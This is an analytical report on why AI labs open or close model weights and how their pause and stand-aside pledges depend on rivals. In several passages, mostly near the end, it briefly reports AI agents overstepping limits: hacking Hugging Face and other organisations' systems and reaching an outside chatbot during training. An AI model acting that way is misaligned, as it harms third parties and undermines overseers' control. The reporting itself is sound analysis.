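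Wang gave a safety reason. He told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological ones, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. His claim is more specific than Zuckerberg's warning of July 2025 because it names a kind of danger. Meta's next steps are also consistent with withholding a model until its danger was reduced. The company gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, reported that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework, and published the weights.

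There are reasons to doubt that safety was the main motive, however. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta might publish less, about when work on Muse Spark began and so before anyone could have tested it. His essay a year later ranked centralisation above the dangers that worried other labs, and he published it days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). If the biological risk was serious enough to keep Muse Spark closed in April, Meta also needed strong evidence that users couldn't remove the extra safety training from the open version. It promised a full evaluation report "soon" but released the weights before publishing it.

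The October 2026 releases help a little to separate these motives. Meta sold its newest model, Muse Wonder, and gave away the one it had just replaced. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-5 and gpt-oss. Commercial self-interest explains this well, since an outdated flagship earns less and publishing it may attract developers and take customers from competitors. Safety could also explain it if Muse Wonder is more dangerous than the older model. Principle explains why Meta published any model, but not why it held back its best one.

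It is harder to say whether Meta planned this in August. When it promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, the model was its best and the company was behind, so the promise looked like a return to its 2024 policy. If Meta had published the weights that month, it would have opened its flagship while trailing, as the position hypothesis predicts. It may have delayed to do the additional safety training, or to put Muse Wonder on sale first.

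### Meta's account and its critics

Meta says it has been consistent. Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that the company had always published some models and not others, and there is evidence for this. In June 2023, between LLaMA and Llama 2, Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox but withheld it for fear of misuse. Zuckerberg had also said publicly, before his 2024 letter, that he might stop publishing if capabilities changed. On this account, Meta was following its old policy when it kept Muse Spark closed, and the two open Muse models show that it still follows that policy.

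Developers were divided when Muse Spark came out, according to VentureBeat. Some saw a necessary change of course after Llama 4, and others saw Meta "closing the gates" now that it had a competitive model. The second view was in effect the position hypothesis. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described the return to open models in August as another attempt to restart a struggling strategy. Nolan suggested that Meta hoped to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to gain a political argument for support from users and government. If so, the return was also a move by a company that was behind.

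The critics have the better case about the flagship. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote a letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" to accompany the release of Meta's best model, though he didn't promise to publish everything. Voicebox was a side project, so withholding it is weak evidence of how Meta treats its main models. By August 2026 he was writing that Meta would "resume" releasing "some" open models, which implies that it had stopped.

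Zuckerberg's 2024 reservations cover only part of Meta's later conduct. He told Patel about the commercial condition but left it out of his letter, where he presented the fact that Meta didn't sell access as a lasting difference from closed labs. Readers of the letter had no warning that Meta might start selling access itself. But he never hid that openness suited the company, and someone who took that self-interest as seriously as the public benefits he cited could have predicted that Meta would hold back its best model once it had one to sell.

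## Other labs: who opened, who closed and where they stood

OpenAI and Meta now both sell their best models and give away lesser ones, although OpenAI was leading when it started doing this and Meta was behind. The table covers eight other developers for comparison. Its last column applies the simple version of the position hypothesis, which is that a lab opens its flagship model when it trails and closes it when it leads.

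| Lab | Earlier promise | What it did | Standing at the time | Reason given | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | None; its chief defended closed models | Opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, kept X1.1 closed that September | Behind Chinese rivals, then level with GPT-5 by its own account | Cheaper tools for developers, more users | Mostly |
| xAI | To open each model once its successor is stable | Opened Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025; Grok 3 apparently overdue | Newcomer, then near the front, then behind | Support for open AI | Poorly |
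| Mistral | Open models as a founding aim | Closed its flagship in 2024, reopened in December 2025 | Second to GPT-4 by its own account, then well behind | Sales pay for research | Largely |
| DeepSeek | Not to become closed | Published its main models, including V4 in 2026 | 5 to 10 points behind on Epoch's index | Hiring, reputation, a strong ecosystem | Untested, as it has never led |
| Alibaba | To make Qwen the Android of AI | Opened many models, kept some of the largest closed | Behind US labs | Wide adoption | Poorly |
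| Ai2 | Full openness | Publishes weights, data and code | Far behind | Science needs all three | Untested, as it has never led |
| Anthropic | None on weights | Closed throughout | Behind, later first on some measures | Avoiding a faster race | No |
| Google | To share AI knowledge responsibly | Published freely until about 2023, then less; opens small models | Leader, then behind OpenAI | Products first | Close to the reverse |

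### Baidu's reversal

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, was the first large Chinese technology company to launch a rival to ChatGPT, and it kept its Ernie models closed. In 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, still said publicly that Ernie would be more powerful than open-source models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu the latest to join open-source movement*. By March 2025, chatbots from ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot AI had become more popular than Baidu's, and developers around the world paid more attention to Qwen and DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). On 30 June Baidu published ten versions of Ernie 4.5, the largest with 424 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

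The Decoder reported that Li said he wanted developers everywhere to be able to build applications without high costs or dependence on one supplier. He had told investors in February that DeepSeek had taught Baidu how much opening its best models could help adoption. This reason is closer to the position hypothesis, because winning users matters most to a company that is losing them. Analysts cited in SiliconANGLE's *China's Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others* (2025) thought Baidu also wanted to make good models so cheap that American labs could no longer charge high fees. Baidu had less income to protect by then, since it had already made every tier of its chatbot free.

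The hypothesis fits 2025 better than 2024. Baidu already trailed OpenAI when Li was defending closed models, so being behind wasn't enough to make Baidu open its own. The arrival of free models that developers preferred may have mattered more. That would fit Habibi's model, in which a company can charge only for its lead over the best free alternative.

Baidu didn't keep its newest models open for long. In September 2025 it launched Ernie X1.1 only through its own services, and on the same day it opened a smaller model with 21 billion parameters. Baidu (2025) claimed that X1.1 beat DeepSeek's R1 overall and was on a par with GPT-5. The hypothesis predicts that a lab will close when it thinks it has caught up, but a company that just wants to sell its best product would do the same. Baidu now says on its Hugging Face page that "true simplicity is rooted in open source".

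### xAI and its overdue model

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. In March 2024, less than two weeks after first suing OpenAI, he promised to open xAI's Grok model within the week, and xAI published the weights of Grok-1 that Sunday under the Apache 2.0 licence. When he launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said xAI would open each model once its successor was mature, and that he expected Grok 2 to be open within a few months.

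In August 2025 xAI open-sourced Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as "our best model last year", and he said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months (Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*). Asked in February 2026 whether xAI would open Grok 3, he answered "Yes". This only repeated his pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described it as fulfilling the pledge. An anonymous post, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, complained that the date had passed and the model was still closed. The post is weak evidence, but there seems to be no report of a release.

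xAI also tightened its terms. The licence for Grok 2.5 bars people from using the model to train competing ones, and Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* called it restrictive. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the final weights as available, but no training code and no weights from before the last stage of training. Musk had sued OpenAI for being closed, yet his own company shared less of Grok 2.5 than OpenAI did of gpt-oss, at least in its licence.

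xAI's record only partly fits the position hypothesis. It opened Grok-1 as a newcomer and kept Grok 4 closed in July 2025, when it scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. But xAI has also kept its newest models closed while trailing. In November 2026 Musk said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "Not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though he expected Grok 5 to pass it in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

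Musk's rule is easy to keep whether xAI leads or trails, because it covers only models that xAI has replaced. Competition is therefore a weaker explanation for a missed date. Grok 3's weights can't have been much use to a competitor by February 2026, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 in January, and it scored 148.2, above even Grok 4. A change of priorities is a likelier explanation. SpaceX bought xAI that February and has since folded it into a larger AI unit, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). But Musk also controls SpaceX, so the person who made the promise was still in charge.

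### Mistral closes and reopens

Three former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 and made open models its selling point. Its first model, Mistral 7B, scored 111 on Epoch's index, far below GPT-4's 126. In February 2024 Mistral launched Large, a closed model, together with a partnership with Microsoft. It claimed that Large was second only to GPT-4 among models that anyone could use through an API. Mistral thus kept its flagship closed when it thought it was near the front but not in the lead.

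Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that selling access would help pay for expensive research and that the company would keep both an open and a paid range. He asked supporters for patience, noting that Mistral had only about 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips. Mistral kept the promise of an open range. In April 2024 it published Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 121, and in July it published the weights of Large 2, but only for research and non-commercial use.

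Beebom reported that Chinese models had overtaken Llama and Mistral among open models by August 2025. Mistral released Large 3 with open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025, and Large 4 followed in October 2026. Mistral therefore closed as it rose and reopened after it had fallen back, as the position hypothesis predicts. It fits the hypothesis best of the eight labs.

Mistral's business explains the same pattern almost as well. In 2024 it was a young company that needed income, and Mensch said so. It later sold many of its services to European companies and governments that want to run models on their own machines, and open weights suit those customers. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why Mistral released Medium 3 as a closed model in May 2025, when it was already well behind the leaders.

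### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his policy of openness in July 2024, before most people outside China had heard of the company. He told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that a lead protected by secrecy is temporary when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek was protected by having a team that kept learning. The company lost little by publishing, he said, and doing so earned it respect and gave its researchers the satisfaction of being followed. When the interviewer noted that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved from open to closed, Liang said that DeepSeek would not, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

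Liang was running a trailing lab when he said this, so the promise required little sacrifice. Keeping it meant giving up much more after DeepSeek released R1 six months later. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model and came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek could then have sold access at a high price, but it went on publishing.

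DeepSeek's licences became more permissive as its models improved. Epoch AI records restrictions on use for V3, which scored 133 in December 2024, about 10 points below OpenAI's o1. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142, about 5 points below o3, and Epoch lists its weights as unrestricted, along with those of V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026). Meta also loosened its terms as it caught up, until Llama 4 fell short.

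Still, DeepSeek has kept its promise while leading among open models, though it hasn't had to do so as the overall leader. This counts against Habibi's version of the hypothesis, which depends on a lead among open models. Money may explain why DeepSeek has kept the promise. It belonged to a hedge fund that Liang had founded, and he said in 2024 that its problem was access to advanced chips, not funding. A lab funded by its owner can afford to forgo income, whether on principle or to attract recruits.

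In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era, a reference to Google's widely shared phone software. On the same day, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max as a closed model. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Max took about three times as much computing to train as the open Qwen3 model released in July. Max scored 144.9 and the open model 145.8. The open model had the advantage of reasoning at length before it answered, but the scores are not evidence that Alibaba was protecting a big lead.

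Alibaba did the same in the spring of 2026, when it sold Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. The model scored 149.1, while Moonshot's free Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and the best American models scored more than 156. The plain hypothesis predicts that a lab this far behind would open its best model. Habibi's model doesn't explain the decision either, because Qwen 3.6 Plus was barely better than the best free model. A cloud company like Alibaba can still profit from closing a middling model if its existing customers find it convenient, and it can use its open Qwen models to attract new ones.

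### Ai2, Anthropic and Google

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, in 2014. Since February 2024 Ai2 has published its OLMo language models with their weights, training data, code and intermediate versions, on the grounds that scientists can't properly study a model without them. Ai2 has never been close to the front, so we can't tell from its record what it would do there. But it gives away far more than a company needs to in order to attract users or recruits, which is evidence that principle is a motive. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science, which Ai2 would build, so closing its models would now also put its income at risk.

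Anthropic is the clearest exception to the position hypothesis. It was far behind OpenAI when former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, but it has never published the weights of Claude. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. It said it would share safety research, and it has published a good deal of it, along with some training data and software tools.

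Anthropic wrote that it had finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and launched it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If that account is right, the company passed up a chance to launch a leading chatbot before ChatGPT. This supports the safety explanation, but it also shows that a safety policy can depend on whether a lab is ahead, because Anthropic became more willing to release Claude as others caught up.

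Anthropic also sells access to its models, so commercial motives explain its secrecy just as well. Because it never promised to release its weights, it has no openness pledge to keep or break. Its pledge to pause dangerous development is a separate matter. Anthropic's record does show that a trailing lab can stay closed for years, recruit good researchers and take the lead.

Google did almost the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. It led the field in 2017, when its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind GPT and almost every later language model. In 2018 it released the code and weights of BERT, then one of the best language models in the world, and promised in its AI principles to "responsibly share AI knowledge" by publishing research. Then ChatGPT overtook its products. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff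 to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had gone further and put a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. A current researcher there told the newspaper they couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Google had therefore been open while it led and became secretive once it was trying to catch up, most likely because its secrets had become more valuable. In 2017 nobody was earning billions from language models, but by 2023 Google could see what its discovery was worth to a rival.

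Google has since opened smaller models and kept its flagships closed, whatever its rank. It released the first Gemma in February 2024, when it trailed OpenAI. It released Gemma 4 in April 2026, weeks after its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above the best models OpenAI and Anthropic had released by then.

### How far open models lag, and why

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. To test significance, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of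 these recalculations.

This is a lenient test. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher outright. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, but Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The average score gap was 8 points, with a likely range of 7 to 11. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

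The true gap is probably larger. Besides the tuning to public benchmarks mentioned earlier, leading labs don't always release their best models, so Epoch can't count those. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost half. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills and about seven months in a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

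Open models would lag behind closed ones even if rank had no influence on anyone's choices, so the lag doesn't prove that labs choose to be open because they trail. No lab that has taken first place on Epoch's index since GPT-4 has published the weights of the model that put it there. As long as that continues, the best open model must come from a lab that trails. Openness could also cause a lab to trail, because a lab that gives its models away earns less from them and has less to spend on the next one.

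The many closed labs that trail are more informative. They include Anthropic in its early years, xAI, Alibaba and 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that published Yi-34B in November 2023 but sold its larger Yi-Large only through an API from May 2024. Trailing therefore doesn't make a lab open its best model, though leading seems to have been enough to keep one closed. A firmer test of whether leading makes labs close would need a lab with a long record of openness to take the lead. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the most likely to do so, but both have so far stayed at least a few months behind.

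### What developers say about companies' motives

Developers who build open models tend to describe openness as a business decision. In *From OSS to Open Source AI*, Ye and Zhou (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked on both open software and open models, six of them at technology companies, two in academic labs and two in independent communities. A community manager at a technology company said start-ups were unlikely to open their models because access to the model was their main product, whereas big companies "have other [additive] services to sell". A model developer at another company said large companies hardly collaborate on open models because they compete.

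The first remark is the complement argument, which fits Alibaba and Google fairly well. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are much smaller and have published some of the best open models. The interviews are also weak evidence about motives, because corporate strategy was a small part of a study about collaboration, the interviewees were partly describing other people's companies, and ten people can't represent an industry.

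The study's larger dataset provides more evidence on one commercial motive for releasing a free model, the hope that outsiders will improve it. Ye and Zhou collected about 1.4 million model repositories from Hugging Face and a similar number of software repositories from GitHub. Among models published by organisations, 79.6% of the people who changed the files belonged to the publisher, 19.4% worked for Hugging Face, and only about 1% were outsiders. In company-owned open software, by contrast, outsiders made 56.7% of the changes, according to an earlier study. The first comparison is based on people and the second on changes, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

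Outsiders took part in discussions about models, but 40% of those discussions were about problems using them and 22% were about performance. In software, 71% of discussions were bug reports or suggestions. One reason for the difference is that a model's weights are billions of numbers that no one can read or edit line by line. Another is cost; one interviewee said their company had spent over $500 million the previous year, 70% of it on computing.

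These findings weaken Habibi's assumption that opening a model makes it improve faster, at least if the improvement has to go into the model itself. Labs that publish a model can still learn from what outsiders discover when they adapt or test it. But if those discoveries are less useful than labs once expected, labs have one less reason to publish, whether they lead or trail.

### Problems with comparing labs

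Eight labs are too few for firm conclusions, and their decisions weren't independent. Baidu opened Ernie after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and xAI published Grok 2.5 within weeks of gpt-oss. DeepSeek's success may therefore explain several openings that otherwise look like separate cases of trailing labs choosing openness.

The choice of dates affects the result. Mistral supports the position hypothesis if the comparison runs from February 2024 to December 2025, but much less if it stops in May 2025. Baidu fits if the record starts in 2025, but badly if it starts in 2024. A researcher who already knows the outcomes can easily choose dates, as well as measures, that produce a pattern. A fairer method would set the comparison points in advance, such as every flagship release since 2023, and record each lab's rank and terms at each one. Nobody seems to have done this across labs.

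"Open" also covers very different terms. Ai2 publishes everything, DeepSeek publishes weights with few conditions, Mistral barred commercial use of Large 2, and xAI restricted how people could use Grok 2.5. Counting all four as open overstates how many labs act on principle, but counting only Ai2 would hide that DeepSeek gives up far more potential income than xAI does.

Chinese labs raise a further difficulty, because the state has its own reasons to want open models. China's five-year plan of 2021 endorsed open source, and the government's AI plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Foreign customers who won't send data to a Chinese company can still run a Chinese model on their own machines. American export controls also limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy to serve customers themselves, so it helps them if others supply the computers. These pressures could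 explain why so many of the best open models are Chinese, even if rank played no part. But they can't explain why Chinese labs differ from each other. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, within three weeks of Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, and both labs faced the same government and export controls.

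## Pledges to cooperate, hold back or pause

Pausing training or standing aside for a rival usually earns a lab less money, whereas ceasing to publish its best model usually earns it more, so pledges to pause or stand aside face different pressures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such pledges, with conditions about what their rivals do.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would also judge whether the other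 project shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to building AGI.

OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, because a lab that stands aside loses only its remaining chance of winning. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth $100 billion to a lab. If a rival is about to succeed and the lab has a 2% chance of beating it, standing aside costs the lab $2 billion in expectation, and helping the winner may offset some of that. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is $40 billion. In 2018 Musk gave OpenAI no chance against Google. Brockman was more hopeful, but hardly anyone would have put OpenAI's chances near 40%. If Google did come close, OpenAI could also have declined to call it value-aligned and kept competing, since the founders had started the lab partly to keep Google from getting there first.

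A lab that is far behind therefore gives up the least by honoring the clause, and a close second, as OpenAI was for part of 2026, gives up the most.

OpenAI has never formally withdrawn the clause. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it cited the clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome, though it now described this as "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing them. The clause and the rest of the Charter survived the 2025 restructuring of OpenAI's for-profit arm, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plans. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

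Altman left the Charter's promise to step aside out of the five principles he published in April 2026. The closest he came was to write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI can publish new principles without repealing the Charter, so Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it reported that the promise had ended. But in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work. Altman had promised to be transparent about such changes, but he didn't explain why he left this commitment out.

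The clause depends on the meaning of AGI, which has also become less clear. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft ended a separate arrangement under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived (Willison, 2026). That September Brockman closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought OpenAI had reached it. If he is right, no other project can reach AGI before OpenAI, and the clause has expired. If the Charter's definition still holds, OpenAI would need to show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which it did not try to do at the launch.

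Anthropic is the most plausible candidate for the clause so far. Safety is its stated purpose, and its models were more capable than OpenAI's for part of the summer. OpenAI responded with new models and lower prices. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it considered the clause, and nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

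In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic explained why it published little capability research and had held back the first Claude, but it didn't promise to stay behind. Some of its critics say that it once promised not to push the frontier. The stronger claim is that its leaders privately assured people that it would match the best models without surpassing them. This claim circulated widely in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and said that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most common tests. No written promise in those terms seems to have come to light, so the claim remains an allegation about private conversations.

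A trailing lab can't break this kind of assurance, so it would not have constrained Anthropic in its first years. Anthropic has since released several models that led the field on at least some measures. If Anthropic did give the assurance, it stopped honouring it at about the time it became able to break it, as the position hypothesis predicts. Otherwise, Anthropic has only changed how cautiously it talks about leading.

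Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now defends being in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to win staff and customers. He wrote that this works better for the leading company, though to some extent for others too, and admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a list of complaints quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic the blunter comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

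The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which measures what AI systems can do, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the gain. METR's team had some disagreements, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

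### From a promise to pause to a promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic called its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. Anthropic pledged to pause if it couldn't put the protections for the next level in place before reaching it.

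Even this pledge had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make the case to the US government for regulation.

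On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. It kept the protections it already had, including those against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. The more demanding protections, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and will do more only if other companies do too or if it has "a clear lead".

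The company gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model passing a danger threshold would persuade other labs and governments to act, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its influence on safety.

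Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepted some of the blame for the surprise that followed. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy if rivals didn't make similar commitments. But he said it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he held Anthropic responsible for that. A commenter quoted an earlier essay on such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed" until protections were ready, and found it odd to read this as meaning that they would delay only if others did too.

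Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to favor it. A pause pledge makes it embarrassing to release a model without adequate protections, and they thought a report admitting the risk would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought it was better for the company to be open about that than to keep the pledge and then argue its way out of it. They also valued the regular risk reports Anthropic now promises.

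They make a reasonable case on honesty, but they concede the critics' main point. For more than two years, Anthropic had earned credit with staff, officials and the public for a pledge it would probably not have kept. Readers who missed the escape clause gave the pledge more credit than its text deserved.

The timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic dropped the pledge because it had fallen behind. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If so, Anthropic was ahead in February, when it weakened its promise. It may have been preparing for a time when its lead would be smaller, or for requirements that it already knew it couldn't meet.

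The new policy, version 3.0, had its first serious test in November. One of its thresholds is AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a filing of 10 November for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The old policy called for adequate protections or a pause at each new level. The new one requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

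### The same condition at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted a similar escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the safety rules under which it later classed Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

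These steps make the clause harder to abuse than an exemption without them, but OpenAI would carry them out itself. It would also decide whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, which is hard to know from outside.

| Pledge | What the lab promised | Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Stop competing with a rival and help it | A safety-minded rival nears AGI first | In the Charter, absent from the 2026 principles |
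| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if protections fall short | Could loosen if a rival passed the threshold without equal protections | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Apply set safeguards to dangerous models | Can loosen if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Still in use |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Go beyond its current protections | Rivals do the same, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Still in use |

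What each of the four pledges requires depends on whether the lab leads or trails, but they put the burden on different labs. OpenAI's 2018 clause binds the lab only when it trails. Anthropic's current policy requires more of the company when it has a clear lead. The two escape clauses depend on what a rival has done, which in practice favours labs that trail. The first lab to build a dangerous kind of system can't point to a careless rival that already has one, but the next lab perhaps can.

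The 2018 clause is the only one of the four that requires a lab to give something up because it is trailing, and the only one that OpenAI has stopped mentioning in its statements of principle.

### What the labs held back in 2026

Both companies have shown more restraint in 2026 than in any earlier year, and most of it went beyond their written pledges.

| Period | Lab | What it held back | Occasion | Standing at the time |
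|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Mythos | Risk of misuse | Several months ahead, by its own account |
| August | OpenAI | Some training | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face | Behind Anthropic on capability and revenue |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Narrowly first on Epoch's index, behind in revenue |
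| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | The same |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, some releases | No incident, by its own account | Level on Epoch's index, ahead in revenue |

OpenAI held back after its systems had done things they weren't supposed to do. It paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In September, an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, connects this and other incidents with OpenAI's decision to suspend work on its strongest models. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to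 KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By the end of November, Epoch had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic paused some of its training environments over the summer, when it found that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, to allow more time to protect their weights from theft and make them behave as intended. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier,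 Anthropic will not use that model for research on making better ones.

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Zuckerberg, whose company trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, doubted that the industry needed a general slowdown.

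Altman limited what he had agreed to. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote in a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had started writing an explicit argument for the safety of a large training run before beginning the run, whereas older frameworks had focused on finished models. Altman also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is hard to reconcile with reserving the right to loosen safeguards when a rival does.

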